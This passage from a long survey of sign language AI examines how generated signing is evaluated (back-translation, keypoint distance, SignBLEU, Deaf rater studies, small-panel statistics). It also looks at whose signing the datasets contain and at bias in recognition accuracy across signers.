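The researchers then repeat the procedure on finished video, to check whether turning the poses into a picture of a person has lost anything.

Back-translation doesn't need a reference recording, so a valid variant can score well if the sign-to-text model has learned it. But the result depends heavily on that model, and sign-to-text models are still weak. In *Direct Translation between Sign Languages*, the back-translators scored 12.1 BLEU on human signing in ASL and 15.6 in Chinese Sign Language. The paper also reports scores of 2.9 and 2.3 from an earlier study that used other back-translators and test sentences. A score of 3 for generated ASL could therefore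 mean that either the generator or the back-translator is bad. *SignGPT* calls its own back-translation measure a noisy proxy because it mixes the generator's errors with the evaluator's.

Back-translation can also overrate generated signing. In the masking tests by Ranum and colleagues, several sign-to-text systems kept most of their BLEU score on German weather forecasts with the hands hidden. Their scores were also several times higher with shuffled frames than with noise in place of the video. A back-translator like these could recover a plausible forecast from generated signing with garbled handshapes or signs in the wrong order, even though a viewer would understand much less.

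The two models may also miss the same information. If the poses leave out the eyebrows, the generator cannot produce a brow raise and the back-translator cannot detect that it is missing. Even when the poses include the face, the back-translator may not use it. The ASL system that Karabüklü and colleagues tested almost always preferred a statement to a yes/no question, regardless of the signer's facial expression. As a back-translator, it would not reward a generator for producing questions properly.

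*Semantic Residual Vector Quantization for Sign Language Generation* (2026) uses two different back-translators, which makes its results less dependent on one model. Its system scored higher than SOKE, a strong earlier generator, with both back-translators on every BLEU and ROUGE score (ROUGE also measures overlap between texts). However, both back-translators work from the same body representation, so both would miss anything that representation leaves out.

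Distance and back-translation scores can also rank systems differently. In *SignRR* (2026), Sign-IDD had the smallest keypoint error of all the generators tested on the weather forecasts, but the paper's own system beat it on every back-translation score. That system starts from recorded signing and refines the whole sequence. It scored 10.96 BLEU, against 6.67 for a method that stitches recorded signs together. Older systems that learn to predict joint positions directly produced smooth motion but very low BLEU. These results are evidence against relying on distance scores, but they depend on a back-translator with the weaknesses above.

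### Faces and grammar

A generator can lead on all the usual scores without producing any facial expression. *SeRV* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares its ASL generator with six others on two datasets, using DTW distance for the body and for the hands, and back-translation BLEU. SeRV came first on all six scores, but its poses do not include facial expression. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the lack of any training signal specifically for handshape or palm orientation. The six scores therefore cannot measure whether SeRV's facial grammar is right.

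Wu and colleagues also asked five professional ASL signers to choose which of three systems best conveyed the text of 20 sentences. They chose SeRV 52 per cent of the time, SOKE 27 per cent and an adapted general motion generator 21 per cent. This supports the automatic ranking of the three systems. But the signers had to choose one of the three and could see the text, so the result doesn't measure how much of SeRV's signing a viewer would understand without the text.

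Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues write in the Apple paper *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers* that current systems translate grammatical structures poorly, leave out facial cues and body language, and produce video and movement of insufficient quality. Their system tries to fix this at the planning stage, where a language model plans the movements of the hands, face and body from the English sentence. The system then turns this plan into a moving skeleton, and the skeleton into video of a realistic signer. A study with 30 Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants found significant progress, but also critical problems to solve before the system meets users' needs.

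Another problem is that most systems still translate one sentence at a time. In September 2026 Apple published *DiscoSign*, a method that uses the surrounding discourse when translating text into glosses. It keeps track of where the signer has placed each person or thing, so that later references point to the correct location. If a generator places a doctor on the left but points to the right to mean the doctor in the next sentence, the pointing refers to someone else. A score that treats each sentence separately can miss this error because each sentence may be acceptable alone.

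### SignBLEU

SignBLEU is an attempt to include the face in the score. Kim, Huerta-Enochian and colleagues (2024), in *SignBLEU*, designed it for systems that translate text into glosses for several parts of the body at once, such as each hand, the head, the eyebrows and the mouth. Each part is a channel. The method divides the signing into blocks, starting a new one whenever a signal in any channel starts or stops. It then counts two kinds of match with a reference:

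- sequences within one channel, such as YOU followed by LIKE on the hands
- combinations across channels within one block, such as LIKE on the hands with raised eyebrows

The formula is like BLEU's, with both kinds of match in the average:

SignBLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ + Σ vₘ log qₘ)

pₙ is the precision for sequences of n signals, qₘ is the precision for combinations of m simultaneous signals, and wₙ and vₘ are their weights. BP is the brevity penalty, which here depends on the number of signals.

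The question YOU LIKE FISH is signed with raised eyebrows, so its reference has four signals, three signs and one brow raise. If a system leaves out the brow raise, a comparison of the hand glosses still gives full marks. SignBLEU restricted to single signals would give 72 out of 100, because all three signals match but the output is one signal short, and e^(1 − 4/3) is 0.72. However, the formula only measures whether the signals produced are in the reference, so a system that raised the eyebrows only on FISH would still get full marks, although the signer has to keep them raised for the whole question.

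Kim and colleagues tested SignBLEU on German, Korean and American sign language data. It agreed with people's ratings of naturalness and faithfulness better than BLEU and the other text scores did. The main obstacle is data, since linguists have to annotate every channel by hand. The ASL collection has the most detailed annotation but only 1,874 examples. The German collection has more than 60,000, but Kim and colleagues list only the hands and mouth among its annotated channels, so a missing brow raise wouldn't affect the score. SignBLEU also scores only the plan for the signing, so it can't detect when an avatar performs a correct plan badly.

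### Checking the scores against Deaf raters

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of automatic scores with signers' judgements. They recruited 13 native Deaf signers, seven for Swiss German Sign Language, four for Italian Sign Language and two for French Sign Language. The raters scored skeleton animations of translated sentences from 0 to 100, giving 11,471 ratings of 2,650 examples. Some animations came from recordings of real signers and the rest from three systems:

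- sign.mt, which looks up each sign in a dictionary, joins the signs together and fingerspells any word it can't find
- sign.mt v2, which skips those words, because the raters found the constant fingerspelling frustrating
- Sockeye, a neural network that generates poses directly from text

The average ratings were 76.6 for the real signers' movements, 30.1 for sign.mt v2, 22.0 for sign.mt and 5.1 for Sockeye. Jiang and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each automatic score and the ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the translations in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and negative if the score tends to reverse the raters' order.

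| Score | All systems together | Within sign.mt | Within sign.mt v2 | Within Sockeye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint distance, no time alignment | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Keypoint distance with DTW | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Tuned DTW distance, hands only | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Back-translation BLEU | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation BLEURT | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
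| Back-translation likelihood | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| One rater with another | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Sockeye scored best of the three systems on the ordinary distance measures, but Deaf raters put it far behind the other two. This is probably because the network learned by minimising its squared error in position, which encourages a model to stay close to an average pose. That keeps the distance small but makes the signing unreadable.

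To improve the distance score, Jiang and colleagues first tested 48 versions of it on the simpler task of finding other recordings of the same ASL sign among unrelated ones. The best versions compared only the hands. One of them reached 0.76 on the translated sentences, almost the same as the agreement between two raters.

However, that figure mostly reflects the large gap between Sockeye and the two dictionary systems. Within a single system, the correlation falls to between 0.04 and 0.26, so the tuned distance can identify a very bad system but is little help in finding a system's bad sentences. It also does not measure the face at all. The study covered only three systems, and a different set could give a quite different overall correlation. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* cites Jiang and colleagues to support using keypoint distance as its main score, but it uses a different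 version of the distance, and their results show that the choice of version matters a lot.

Back-translation likelihood was the most consistent score. Researchers use a sign-to-text model to calculate the probability of the original sentence given the generated signing, which avoids comparing a translation's wording with the original. Raters gave sign.mt an average of 22 and Sockeye 5. The likelihood also separated the two systems clearly, but BLEU hardly did, at 3.46 and 3.44. However, the likelihood put sign.mt well ahead of sign.mt v2, which the raters preferred. Sign.mt's fingerspelling of missing words probably helped the model recover the sentence, even though people found it tiresome to watch.

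The ratings are also an imperfect standard. After sorting the scores into seven bands, Jiang and colleagues found only modest agreement between raters (a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Raters who saw the same example twice did not always rate it the same way (a kappa of 0.49). The researchers suggest that the field lacks a clear definition of a good translation into a sign language. They recommend likelihood as a main score and human evaluation for the final assessment.

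### BackTranslation2.0

Cory, Ivashechkin and colleagues (2026), in *BackTranslation2.0*, split the judgement into four parts, so that one kind of error cannot disappear into an average:

- grammatical correctness, including the use of space and the direction of verbs
- phonological accuracy, meaning the right handshape, movement, location, palm orientation and facial signals
- motion fluency
- generation fidelity, meaning whether the figure looks realistic and anatomically possible

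Specialised programs first collect evidence from the video, such as which signs appear, where the signer places them and how smooth the movement is. Language models then compare this evidence with what the source sentence should look like in the sign language. They check the signs, the hands, the face and body, and the direction of movement separately. Fixed formulas turn the results into four separate scores and an overall score, and a language model writes an explanation. In the example of ONE and TWO, the wrong finger would count as a phonological error, but holding the hands lower would not have to count as an error.

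Cory and colleagues tested the method against ratings of generated British Sign Language (BSL) from native Deaf raters, collected with a procedure that linguists and deaf experts developed together. They compared it with six existing scores and report that it correlated strongly with the raters on all four qualities it measures. The raters scored the same qualities, so this is a fair test of whether the method can replace their ratings of BSL. It is weaker evidence for other sign languages, because the method depends on language models correctly predicting the grammar and signs of each one. If a model predicts only the standard form of a sign, it could mark a regional variant as wrong, just as a keypoint distance does.

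## How Deaf viewers judge generated signing

Deaf signers rated animations for Jiang and colleagues by giving each one a single score out of 100. They scored the dictionary system higher when it skipped unknown words than when it fingerspelled them, although skipping a word loses part of the message. A single score doesn't show whether a rater was judging how well the message came across or how tiring the video was to watch. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking separate questions.

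| What researchers want to know | What they ask viewers to do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Retell the message or answer questions about it | Signers who have not seen the text |
| Correctness | Judge whether the signing is grammatical and matches the intended sentence | Fluent signers who know the intended sentence |
| Naturalness | Rate how lifelike the movement, face and body look | Fluent signers |
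| Acceptance | Say whether they would use it on a website, at a station or with a doctor | The people who would have to rely on it |

The four often give different results. The 12 Deaf raters in *SignGPT* compared that system with MotionGPT, a general motion generator that the researchers had retrained on signing. SignGPT scored 4.35 out of 5 for smooth movement and 3.67 for whether its replies made sense, while MotionGPT scored 1.26 and 2.71. SignGPT's lead was about three points on smoothness and one point on meaning.

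Preference and understanding can differ too. *Attitudes Toward Signing Avatars Vary Depending on Hearing Status* (Quandt, Willis and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Deaf young adults received maths problems from a human signer and from an avatar. They all preferred the human but solved the problems equally well with both. In another study, viewers understood a realistic avatar and a cartoon-like one equally well but found the cartoon-like one more appealing.

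Many papers report "comprehension" when they have only asked people whether they understood. Li (2026), in *Human-Centered Editable Speech-to-Sign-Language Generation*, reports a 28 per cent gain in comprehension for a system that lets users correct the generated signing. Li measured this with five-point ratings of how accurate the animation seemed. Someone who has just corrected a sentence knows what it is supposed to mean, so a higher rating is unsurprising. Li also attributes the same gain to editing in one part of the paper and to the system's speed in another.

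Self-ratings can miss misunderstandings because viewers often don't notice them. A viewer who mistakes a signed train time of 13:20 for 3:20 may still find the signing easy to follow.

### A comprehension test with train announcements

Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability*, tested what viewers understood. They recruited nine signers through a Deaf culture centre in Berlin. The avatar could play six animated German Sign Language sentences about trains. It appears in a HoloLens 2, a headset that adds images to the wearer's view of the room.

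The researchers tested whether people understood more when they could adjust the avatar. Each participant watched three sentences with a fixed avatar and three with one they could move, turn and resize with hand gestures. Half started with the fixed version. In each set, the researchers described a situation, such as waiting for a train at a station, before only one of the sentences.

The scoring had four steps:

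1. The participant repeated the sentence in German Sign Language.
2. A professional interpreter translated the retelling into spoken German.
3. The researchers divided the original sentence into its smallest units of meaning, such as a time, a place or a direction.
4. They gave each unit 1 point if the participant had reproduced its meaning and 0 if not. A second version of the scoring allowed half points when a participant repeated a sign and offered several possible meanings, one of them correct.

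On average, participants understood less than half of the units, and the two versions of the scoring agreed. Most retellings were fragments, and sometimes a participant understood nothing. Being able to adjust the avatar made no clear difference.

The errors are more informative than the average. In German Sign Language, "Hanover" and "blue" have the same hand sign, and signers distinguish them by mouthing the word. This avatar doesn't mouth, so its sign for "Hanover" could also mean "blue". Participants often mistook the sign PLAN for "technical", and some saw 3 instead of 13 because the handshapes are similar. Participants also missed the beginnings of sentences, and sometimes whole sentences, because they were still looking at the menu to see whether their tap had worked. Raters watching finished clips would not have had this problem.

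In questionnaires afterwards, participants rated both versions negatively overall and rated the avatar's appeal above its usefulness. They found the adjustable version more demanding. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, every participant rated it above 50, while ratings of the fixed version covered the whole scale.

Even so, five of the nine participants said they would want to adjust an avatar if it was easy to do, two were undecided and two preferred a fixed one. Most therefore approved of a feature that had made the system harder to use and had not helped them understand it. They were judging the idea of an adjustable avatar, and some said it was difficult to answer based on the one they had just used. In the interviews, acceptance also depended on whether people thought avatars would replace human interpreters.

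The study has several weaknesses. The two versions used different sentences, and those for the adjustable avatar were generally longer, which could have hidden a benefit of adjusting it. Retelling also tests memory, and few people could repeat a train number, a city, an arrival time and a change of platform after one viewing. The researchers didn't test how much participants would have retold after watching a person. Participants would probably have left out some of the missing half even with a human signer. But they leaned forward and squinted at the avatar, which they did not do with the interpreter, so the avatar was probably the main difficulty.

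Each unit also counted the same, even though a traveller who catches the train number but misses "cancelled" has not understood the main message. Wasserroth and colleagues say they did not assess whether the most important units got through. They ran no significance tests on the comprehension scores because they lacked the expertise in German Sign Language to validate the scores fully. One of the nine participants was a hearing interpreter, and one could not start the animation in the first round, so the numerical results come from eight people.

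### Hearing status and age of learning to sign

Viewers also differ in how they judge the same signing. In an online survey by Quandt and colleagues at Gallaudet University, 184 ASL users (83 deaf, 34 hard of hearing and 67 hearing) watched three signers produce the same eight signs, including MILK and LIBRARY.

- One signer was a native ASL user on video.
- One was an avatar animated from motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's body.
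- One was a computer-synthesised avatar, whose movements a person had specified in code.

The same woman appeared in the video, wore the markers and wrote the code, so the differences come mainly from the technique. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answers to related questions. "Attitude" combines how comfortable people would feel with the signer, whether they would trust important news from it, such as a hurricane warning, and whether they would share personal information with it.

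| Average rating out of 5 | Human on video | Motion-capture avatar | Synthesised avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.62 | 3.79 | 2.62 |
| Looks natural | 4.62 | 3.46 | 2.17 |
| Attitude | 4.40 | 3.02 | 2.65 |
| Creepy | 1.46 | 2.54 | 3.61 |

The motion-capture avatar scored 0.77 points lower on attitude than on ease of understanding, while the human signer's two scores differed by 0.22 points. Many people could apparently follow this avatar but didn't want to rely on it.

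Deaf participants had a less favourable attitude to the three signers on average (3.17) than hearing (3.44) and hard-of-hearing participants (3.65). They also found the signing harder to understand than hearing participants did. Hearing status is hard to separate from the age at which participants started learning ASL, which averaged about 6 for deaf, 11 for hard-of-hearing and 17 for hearing participants.

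Age of learning ASL mattered mainly for ratings of the synthesised avatar. The later people had learned, the higher they rated this avatar on understanding, naturalness, attitude and overall impression, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.39. For the motion-capture avatar, only attitude showed a clear link, and it was weak (0.17). Late learners found the human signer slightly harder to understand (−0.20). Early signers therefore saw a bigger difference between the person and the worst avatar. Quandt and colleagues conclude that early signers are the most sensitive to poor movement.

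A developer who tests a bad avatar on hearing people who learned ASL as adults is therefore likely to get flattering ratings. But the viewer's background matters much less than the avatar. The signer shown accounted for 32 to 46 per cent of the variation in the four main ratings, and the viewer's hearing status for 3 per cent or less.

Before seeing any videos, participants also said where avatars could be helpful. They were significantly less positive about an avatar interpreting a face-to-face meeting than about one on a website or in a public place such as an airport. The three groups did not differ on this. A general question about whether people like signing avatars would not have revealed the difference between settings.

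The understanding scores in the table are self-ratings of single signs, so they don't measure grammar or how well viewers could follow a whole message. Participants also saw each sign from all three signers, and anyone who had just watched the human signer produce LIBRARY could easily recognise it from an avatar. The avatars date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the effect of age of learning is still a reason to record when each rater learned to sign.

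### The SeRV and SignGPT panels

Two papers from September 2026 used very different panels. Wu and colleagues tested their generator, SeRV, with five professional ASL signers. The other paper, *SignGPT*, presents a system that is separate from the UK research project of the same name.

| | SeRV | SignGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 professional ASL signers, unpaid, hearing status not given | 12 Deaf ASL users aged 20 to 30, each with at least 10 years of ASL |
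| Material | 20 sentences | 1,000 signed questions |
| Allocation | Every rater saw every sentence | Three raters per question, 250 questions per rater |
| Task | Choose which of three avatars best conveys the text | Rate replies from two systems for meaning and for smoothness |
| Text shown | The sentence being signed | The question, but not the reply |
| Human signer included | No | No |
| Total | 100 choices | 12,000 ratings |

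Both teams hid the names of the systems and shuffled the order, so raters could not favour the researchers' own system knowingly.

The five signers in the SeRV study could not reject all three avatars, so their choices cannot show that any of the avatars is good. The study also left out MaDiS, the strongest rival in the paper's automatic tests, because its code came out after the study had gone to participants. For their automatic score, Wu and colleagues used recorded human signing as a baseline. On How2Sign, the human movement scored 8.2 BLEU after back-translation, and SeRV's movement scored 3.67. Showing the same recordings to the five signers would have given their choices a similar point of reference.

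Wu and colleagues also had hearing volunteers check the 3D movement data they had reconstructed from online ASL videos. The volunteers compared 50 reconstructions with the original videos, and judged that the movement matched well or very well in 84 per cent of their 300 ratings. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the volunteers knew ASL. Someone who doesn't sign can see that an arm moves the wrong way, but may not notice a small change of handshape that turns one sign into another.

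SignGPT's panel is stronger because the raters were Deaf, covered many more sentences, and judged meaning and movement separately, with instructions to ignore one while rating the other. But the rating for meaning, which the paper calls appropriateness, doesn't measure whether they understood the reply as the system intended. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which colours would look good, and the system's English reply suggests a bold red and a deep blue. If the avatar had signed green and yellow instead, a rater could still have given full marks, because green and yellow also answer the question.

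A low mark is also ambiguous, because an error at any of three steps could cause it. SignGPT translates the signed question into English, a small language model writes a reply, and SignGPT signs it. The average of 3.67 is hard to interpret because no fluent human signer's replies were rated on the same scale. The panel was aged 20 to 30, so the study didn't test how well older signers would follow the avatar.

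### What small panels can establish

Suppose 15 Deaf viewers watch an avatar and 12 of them answer a question about it correctly, which is 80 per cent. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the whole population that these 15 people represent:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.8), n is the number of viewers (15), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 55 to 93 per cent, so the avatar could be failing nearly half of its viewers or fewer than one in ten. With 48 correct out of 60, also 80 per cent, the interval narrows to between 68 and 88 per cent.

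Comparisons between signers have the same problem. If all 15 viewers understood an equally difficult sentence from a human signer, three of them did worse with the avatar and nobody did better. If the avatar and the human were equally clear, those three viewers would all do better with the same signer one time in four. The study would therefore be weak evidence that the avatar is worse and no evidence that it is as good.

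Many panels try to make up for having few people by showing each of them many clips. This helps less than it seems to, because one person's judgements resemble each other. A signer who dislikes the way one avatar moves will probably mark it down in every sentence. Statisticians adjust for this with the following formula:

effective number of judgements = (k × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

k is the number of raters, m is the number of clips each of them judges, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. The SeRV study had five raters and 20 sentences. If ρ is 0.3, the 100 choices are worth 100 / 6.7, or about 15 independent ones.

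Wu and colleagues report that the signers chose SeRV 52 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. If the 100 choices are independent, the 95 per cent interval is 42 to 62 per cent, which is clearly above chance. With 15 effective choices, it is 29 to 74 per cent, which includes chance. If ρ is only 0.1, the 100 choices are equivalent to about 34 independent ones, and the lower bound is about 36 per cent, just above chance. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how consistent each of the five signers was. Wu and colleagues could calculate this from their data, but they report only the overall percentages.

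With ρ at 0.3, five raters can never provide more than the equivalent of about 17 independent judgements, however many clips they watch. Twenty raters who judge five clips each make 100 judgements, equivalent to about 45 independent ones.

The same calculation reduces SignGPT's 3,000 ratings of each system on each scale to about 40. The comparison between its two systems is more reliable because every rater scored both, so a strict rater lowers both averages and leaves the difference between them roughly the same. Concluding that these raters found SignGPT's replies more appropriate than MotionGPT's is safer than treating 3.67 as a precise measure of quality.

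These formulas also assume that the raters are a fair sample of the people who will use the system. If they all come from one club, university or age group, the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated intervals show.

### Interpreters as raters

WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, held competitions for sign language systems in 2022 and 2023. The organisers offered human evaluation of generated signing, but nobody submitted any. Every entry translated Swiss German Sign Language into German. The results still matter because the organisers had to decide who should judge signing and what a good score is.

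Müller, Ebling and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the First WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT22)*, hired four trained interpreters whose native language was German to watch each signed clip and score its translations from 0 to 100. Human translations averaged 87 and the best system's averaged 2. Müller, Alikhani and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the Second WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT23)*, did the same with three interpreters, and the averages were 84 and 0.7. The best system in 2023 got almost no sentences right except the standard greeting and introduction of a news programme.

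The interpreters agreed closely in 2023, with a kappa of 0.80, whereas Jiang and colleagues' Deaf raters had reached only 0.36 on generated signing, also with seven bands. Agreement was easier for the interpreters because nearly all the machine translations at WMT were worthless and most of the human ones were good, while the quality of generated signing more often falls in between. The gap therefore doesn't mean that interpreters are more reliable.

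Interpreters are well suited to comparing a signed video with written German, but they are a poor substitute for Deaf viewers when the output is signing. A hearing interpreter is a native speaker of the spoken language and may understand signing that keeps its word order, even if a Deaf person with weaker English or German would struggle. Many hearing interpreters also learned to sign as adults, and late learners rated more leniently in the survey by Quandt and colleagues.

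Studies often don't separate deaf and hearing signers. Li analysed 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing signers and five interpreters together, so a fifth of the sample may have judged by different standards. Lakhal and Bowden conclude from their study that developers should involve the Deaf community, but their raters were five "native BSL interpreters" whose hearing status they don't give. Some interpreters are deaf, so readers can't infer hearing status from the job title. Researchers should record each rater's hearing status and age of learning to sign, and report the groups' results separately.

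### Designing a better test

The score for a human signer on the same sentences serves as the upper baseline, which can be well below 100. In the 2023 WMT results, human translations scored 98.6 on example sentences from a sign language dictionary but only 68.8 on television news. The organisers suggest that the live news interpreters had left out some content, that some clips started or ended mid-sentence, and that isolated sentences had lost their context. A system that scored 60 on that news material would be close to the human level.

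A video of a person signing a sentence shows how much of it viewers can understand. A second baseline, the avatar driven by motion capture of a person, shows how much of that is lost by using the avatar. In *MMS Player* (2025), a paper on open-source software for animating signing avatars, raters compared two synthesised versions of a sentence with the same avatar driven by motion capture of a person signing the whole sentence. If the motion-capture version also does badly, the avatar's hands or face are probably at fault, and better translation won't help. One flaw was that the motion-capture version always appeared on the right, so raters could learn to expect the best version there.

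The language of the questions matters as much as the language of the clips. The scale for understanding in *MMS Player* runs from "Wholly Unintelligible" through "Predominantly Unintelligible" and "Partially Unintelligible" to "Wholly Clear". These distinctions are hard to draw in a second language. Wasserroth and colleagues let participants choose between written and signed questionnaires, with professional interpreters signing the materials. The researchers gave the interpreters the text in advance and asked them to translate it consistently, but acknowledge that live interpreting still varies. Video of a Deaf signer asking each question would give everyone the same wording.

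Signed answer options have their own weakness, because a viewer can match a sign in the clip to the same sign in the right answer without knowing what it means. Pictures, a map or a timetable avoid this. For the train announcements, a viewer could point to the platform where they would now wait.

Viewers must also not know the text beforehand. Someone who has read "Hanover" will see that word in the avatar's sign, even if other viewers may see "blue". But only someone who knows the intended message can judge whether the signing is correct. The same panel can test both comprehension and correctness if viewers first retell the message, then see the intended sentence and judge how well the signing expressed it. Finally, they say where they would accept such a signer.

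Each viewer should see a given sentence only once, so that nobody can use the human's version to understand the avatar's. Half of the panel can watch the human sign one sentence and the avatar sign another, while the other half sees the reverse. This way, a difficult sentence affects both signers' results equally. Some sentences should come with the context a real user would have, since a person standing on a train platform already expects information about trains.

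Tests like this are slow, which helps explain why so many papers rely on ratings. Wasserroth and colleagues needed about an hour per participant for six sentences, including the questionnaires and an interview. In 2022, the WMT interpreters rated 200 to 250 translations an hour. Developers comparing many versions of a system can reasonably use ratings to choose among them and save the comprehension test for the version they intend to release.

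## Whose signing the systems learn from

Even a well-chosen panel of viewers cannot show how a system handles signers whose recordings are missing from its data. Representation can mean whose signing researchers use to train and test the system, or it can mean depiction, which is how the output portrays Deaf people, including an avatar's race, appearance and style of signing. A developer can change the depiction without changing the data, for example by giving an avatar a Black woman's face and animating it with a white man's signing.

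### Interpreters, Deaf signers and learners

Phoenix-2014T, the most widely used translation dataset, features nine interpreters. *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* (Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of them signed half of the clips, and another two signed fewer than 2 per cent between them.

*Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) examines who signs in the 43 public datasets used by recent papers. In 16 of them, all the signers are deaf or hard of hearing, and the signers in another 12 are not identified. Three datasets contain only interpreters, but 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used them.

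Interpreted broadcasts are attractive because they are plentiful and come with text. BOBSL, a collection of interpreted BBC programmes, has 1,660 hours of British Sign Language (BSL). In *YouTube-SL-25*, Tanzer and Zhang (2024) found only 74 hours of suitably captioned BSL on YouTube.

Most interpreters are hearing, however, and have little time to plan a sentence while someone is speaking. Deaf viewers have reported trouble understanding the interpreters in some of the broadcasts that researchers use as data. *Cripping AI* cites a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China in which fewer than 10 per cent could fully understand the interpreting on television. Hearing interpreters there usually follow Chinese grammar. The survey did not cover the broadcasts in these datasets, but it shows how much interpreted signing can differ from the signing Deaf people use with each other.

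Deaf signers in a dataset may not sign as they normally would. The ten signers in CSL-Daily perform set sentences, and many datasets contain only single signs. *State Space Models are Effective Sign Language Learners* (2026), which tests recognition of ASL signs, reports that its training data comes mainly from fluent adults who sign carefully in good light. It lists children, elderly people and learners as under-represented, and says the model may not work for some groups, including signers with motor differences.

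Some newer datasets rely on learners. All 20 signers in *SIGMA-ASL* (2026), which combines several kinds of sensor, are novices. A system trained on those 20 people may not be able to interpret native Deaf signers, who often sign faster, blend signs together more and use richer facial signals. NVIDIA's *It's a Sign* describes a platform, built with the American Society for Deaf Children, that accepts recordings from people of any skill level.

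Including less fluent signing in training data can be reasonable. Tanzer and Zhang accepted competent learners because many deaf people learn to sign late, and a sign-to-text system should understand them too. They advise more caution with sign generation, since a generator copies the signing it is trained on. A hearing beginner is also a poor substitute for a deaf adult who learned to sign at 15 and has used sign language daily since.

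### ASL Citizen and FSboard

The following datasets show how differently researchers obtain recordings.

| Dataset | Signers | Material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix-2014T | 9 interpreters | Weather forecasts | Television |
| BOBSL | Interpreters | BBC programmes | Television |
| WLASL | 119 people, hearing status unknown | Single ASL signs | Websites, without the signers' consent |
| ASL Citizen | 49 Deaf and 3 hard-of-hearing people | Single ASL signs | Signers filmed themselves for pay |
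| FSboard | 147 Deaf people | Fingerspelled phrases | Signers filmed themselves for pay |

*ASL Citizen* (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset meant for building a dictionary in which users look up a sign by performing it. Participants watched a paid ASL model produce a sign, then recorded their own version on a webcam. The dataset contains 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs. The signers were aged 20 to 72 and came from 16 US states.

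Deaf researchers contacted the participants directly, and the consent materials began with ASL videos. Participants received a $30 gift card for every 300 videos. The researchers blurred backgrounds that showed other people, certificates or religious symbols, but left the signers' faces visible.

A system trained on ASL Citizen ranked the right sign first for 63 per cent of videos from people who were not in its training data, and in the top ten for 91 per cent. On 1,075 signs that ASL Citizen shares with WLASL, it was right 74 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for a system trained on WLASL. Both were tested on ASL Citizen videos, which favoured the first system because it had trained on similar recordings. Even so, asking for consent did not make the dataset worse.

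The way signs were collected also limited what people could contribute. A review by Desai and colleagues notes that ASL Citizen participants were asked to copy a model signer's version of each sign instead of giving their own. Sem-Lex, a similar dataset, discarded signs that were not on a fixed list. If that list comes from dictionaries that favour white signers, a dataset can include Black signers and still lose the signs they use among themselves. Two of the review's five authors had worked on ASL Citizen.

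*FSboard* (Georg, Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) has a narrower purpose, which is to let people fingerspell instead of typing on a phone. A Deaf media organisation recruited 147 signers whose main language was ASL. They recorded 266 hours of names, addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and short phrases, and earned about $300 per 1,000 phrases, which typically took 8 to 12 hours. The recordings cover a good range of skin tones but lack the lightest and darkest. Raters judged only 36 per cent of the signers to look masculine.

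FSboard's signers agreed to let videos in which they are recognisable be published. Georg and colleagues ask users not to identify the signers or create deepfakes of them, and to blur their faces in publications. But the data's open licence lets anyone copy and adapt the videos if they give credit, so following these requests is largely voluntary.

### Results for new signers

Many tests include signers who also appear in the training data. Artiaga and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap by retraining three gloss-free systems nine times on Phoenix-2014T, each time leaving out one interpreter and testing only on that person.

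| System | BLEU, standard test | BLEU, unseen signers (average) | Lowest and highest for one signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.4 | 10.5 | 3.6 and 17.3 |
| GASLT | 15.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 and 13.4 |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 and 5.4 |

SignCL scored highest on the standard test but by far the lowest with new signers. GASLT scored much lower than GFSLT-VLP on the standard test but almost matched it with new signers. On one signer, GFSLT-VLP scored 3.6 and GASLT scored 10.1, so difficult signing alone does not explain the lower score. Few test sentences also appeared in training, so repeated sentences were not the main cause of the drop with new signers.

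Artiaga and colleagues kept the original training settings, and SignCL might have done better with new ones. The paper's abstract gives only results for single signers, such as 3.6 for GFSLT-VLP, which makes the drop look larger than it is on average. Even judged by the averages, a published score on this dataset is a poor guide to how well a system will do with a signer it wasn't trained on.

Many sentences in CSL-Daily are each signed by several different people, so a system may have seen a test sentence in training, signed by someone else.

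### Gender, skin tone and speed

ASL Citizen already tests systems on signers who are not in the training data, and accuracy still ranged from 43 to 75 per cent across those signers. Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani (2024), in *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models*, looked for the reasons in two systems, one that uses the video itself and one that uses pose keypoints. The video system recognised 67.8 per cent of men's signs and 59.1 per cent of women's. The gap was larger for the keypoint system, which recognised 68.4 per cent of men's signs and 52.0 per cent of women's.

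Of the 35 people in the training data, 21 were women, so a shortage of women cannot explain this gap. The test set had only six women and five men, so individual differences may account for much of it. If one of the six women scored 30 points below the others, that would lower the women's average by five points. Participants' lighting also varied, and some mouthed the English word, repeated the sign or fingerspelled it first.

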